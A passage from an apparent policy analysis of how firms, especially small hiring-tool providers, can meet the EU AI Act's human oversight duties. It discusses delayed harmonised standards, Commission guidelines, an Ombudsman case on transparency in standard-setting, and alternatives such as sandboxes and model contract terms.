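The European Commission has published guidelines on banned practices and on the definition of an AI system, but neither set explains how to comply with Article 14. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft also covers the role of human oversight in classification.

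Those guidelines could save some companies more money than any standard, because a provider that learns its product is not high-risk avoids the oversight duties altogether. The small firm's tool, however, will almost certainly count as high-risk, so the duties will still apply.

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems and on responsibilities along the supply chain. These guidelines would help the small firm most, but they still appear to be in preparation. They could explain what information the model company must provide, or whether an employer may read 25 sample applications a week when the instructions specify 50. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it could also use guidance to fill gaps left by late standards.

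Guidelines do not create a presumption of conformity, and courts may disagree with them. Guidelines are still likely to influence the national authorities that enforce the Act. For a firm that mainly fears an unexpected interpretation by its regulator, clear guidelines in early 2027 might be more useful than a standard that arrives in November.

### Delay, price and complexity

The standards are far behind schedule. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It then made a new request, whose deadline was August 2025 according to the Parliament's research service and August 2026 according to the Council of the EU. The human oversight standard missed both deadlines.

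The place of human oversight in the series also changed. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE told companies in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) to expect it in Part 1 of the framework, together with logging and transparency. On 11 March, the Serbian standards institute registered Part 3, which then covered transparency and human oversight (ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026)). A later list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gives each of the three subjects its own part. The Spanish guide still refers readers to Part 1.

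The lack of a finished standard creates problems even if the final text is good. If the small firm in the earlier example spends €150,000 on alerts now and a fifth of the work turns out not to fit the standard, it loses €30,000. If it waits for the standard, it may have less than six months to build and test everything.

CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with measures they call exceptional and temporary. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says they asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard that passes its enquiry skips the usual formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC say the process remains inclusive because working groups see each draft before the enquiry and anyone can comment during it.

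This should save months, but a standard could gain legal effect before the committee has corrected the faults it has listed. For human oversight, that may be better than having no standard in December 2027. The Commission's review would then matter more, because it would be the last check before companies could rely on the text.

Price is a weaker objection, at least for companies. DIN sells the human oversight draft from €105.20 and the international one from €74.40. Even ten documents at the higher price would cost little more than four hours with a lawyer at the lowest rate. Applicants and small charities also have to pay to see draft rules that may affect them, which is more troubling. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose these standards once it has cited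 them, but says the ruling does not apply to drafts.

The complexity of the standards costs a small firm more than buying the documents does. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from data quality to cybersecurity, and a small firm needs most of them. JTC 21 is preparing a separate report to explain how they fit together. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, their main concerns included the level of detail and how the standards interact.

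A large company can assign a person to each standard, while the firm with ten employees may have one person for all of them. Spending two days reading each document would cost only about €4,800, but working out how the standards overlap is harder. For example, if the risk management standard and the human oversight standard each require a record of the same risk, the firm needs to know whether one record satisfies both.

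### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards are developed. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, the working documents and the names of the experts' employers.

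The Commission's reply cites a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. According to ETUC's newsletter, 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded, and the sample may not be representative. If all the non-respondents came from industry, these groups' share could be as low as 38%.

The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. The trade unions, for instance, receive about €366,000 a year from the EU for all their work on standards. At the €64,000 salary that the 2021 study assumed for a data scientist, this would pay for fewer than six people to cover every subject from lifts to AI, while a large technology company could afford six people for AI alone.

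Other groups have some power in the committee. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission also argues that the work needs engineers from industry, because companies know the technology and will be the main users of the standards. It adds that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone who provides AI systems.

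That is a good reason not to copy those rules, but it doesn't explain why the public should not know where the experts work. The Commission says it has no record of their employers, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them. It also refuses to release working documents, saying this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies reply that they have gone beyond their usual practice by setting up a website and distributing a public newsletter. According to the newsletter, all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

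In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho called the lack of access to agendas, minutes and membership significant, reasoning that harmonised standards become part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. She noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public should also have access to documents from the drafting stage.

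The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful (European Ombudsman). But she also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

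Legislators may soon have an opportunity to require the publication of each expert's employer. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the one that governs European standards. A duty to publish this information would cost little and would not exclude anyone.

### Technical committees and judgements about rights

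Even a perfectly balanced committee could not use engineering expertise to decide how much oversight is worth paying for. In the staffing example, reading every application instead of only the flagged ones corrects 800 more scores a year and costs another €608,000. Whether those corrections justify the expense depends on how much society values fair access to jobs.

The Commission's checklist makes this harder because it says a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. If the committee sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, it interprets "effective" for the whole EU. If it leaves the number out, each provider still has to choose one, and much of the expected saving is lost.

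Commission officials provide some safeguard by attending the meetings as observers and reviewing the result. The European Parliament and national governments can also formally object to a standard they think does not fully satisfy the Act, but only after the Commission has cited it, when companies may already have built products around it.

Under Article 41, the Commission could also write its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption. It said in its February reply that it had no plans to do this, but would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. It values the technical knowledge and consensus that committees provide.

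The committee could sensibly standardise methods, such as how to plant errors in a test and how to report the results. The Commission could then decide publicly how good the results have to be for a hiring tool or a medical device. Providers would all be measuring the same thing, though both bodies would still need better evidence on what overseers can achieve.

### Other ways to reduce the burden

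Several other remedies could work alongside standards. Each reduces some of the four burdens and leaves the others mostly as they are:

| Remedy | Cost | Limits of human ability | Confidentiality | Unclear responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Less legal advice, perhaps less review | Better design and tests | Little effect | Could limit what providers leave to deployers |
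| Commission guidelines | Less legal advice | Little effect | Could define necessary information | Could explain who does what |
| Sector-specific rules | Fewer duplicate duties | Measures that suit a known task | Little effect | Clearer roles in that sector |
| Simplified duties for small firms | Less paperwork | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Regulatory sandbox | Help for participants | A chance to test with real overseers | The regulator can see secrets | Early advice on roles |
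| Model contract terms | Less negotiation | No effect | Standard rules for sharing secrets | Written division of work |

Hacker, Kilian and Costas proposed sector-specific rules, among other reforms, in their study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Such rules can be more concrete than prEN 18229-3, which is meant for every sector. European breast screening programmes, for example, can specify two readers per mammogram because the task is always much the same. A rule for hiring could require a recruiter to open every application before rejecting it.

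Such a rule would leave little to interpret and be easy to check, but it could cost an employer hundreds of thousands of euros a year. It also would not address how carefully the recruiter reads. A provider whose tool ranks both job applicants and students might have to follow two sets of rules, so sector-specific rules work best for companies that already specialise.

The 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit duties that a product's own safety law already covers, which should keep manufacturers from having to document the same measure twice. Hiring tools have no comparable safety law, so legislators would have to write one before the same approach could apply to them.

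Simplified duties reduce small firms' paperwork. These firms may submit shorter technical documentation on a form the Commission must provide, and the amendment extends several such measures to somewhat larger companies. If the documentation took the small firm 200 hours (an invented figure) and the form halved that, the firm would save €3,200. The employer would still pay €32,000 a year for recruiters to read the flagged applications. Exempting small providers from the oversight requirement itself would save more, but a wrong score does the same harm regardless of the provider's size.

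A regulatory sandbox could do more to address people's ability to oversee an AI system. The small firm could test its alerts on real recruiters, show the authority the results and ask whether they are good enough. Article 57 protects participants from fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority can also examine the scoring instructions without requiring the firm to show them to customers.

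But a sandbox can help only the firms it admits. Each EU country should have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for hiring tools begin, so few firms could complete a test in time. Other firms would benefit if the authority published what it learned, as AESIA did with its guide. The authority could report that recruiters missed most errors on a certain kind of screen, without naming the firm or revealing its method.

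Model contract terms would address confidentiality and responsibility most directly. They could include the confidentiality rules and the division of work suggested earlier, though the AI Office's terms would cover only contracts between providers and their suppliers.

The terms would be voluntary, so the model company could refuse them. The small firm could still cite them when it asked for notice of model changes, and the supplier would have to explain why it rejected terms that the AI Office considered fair. Large public employers could buy only from providers that accept the terms, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to agree.
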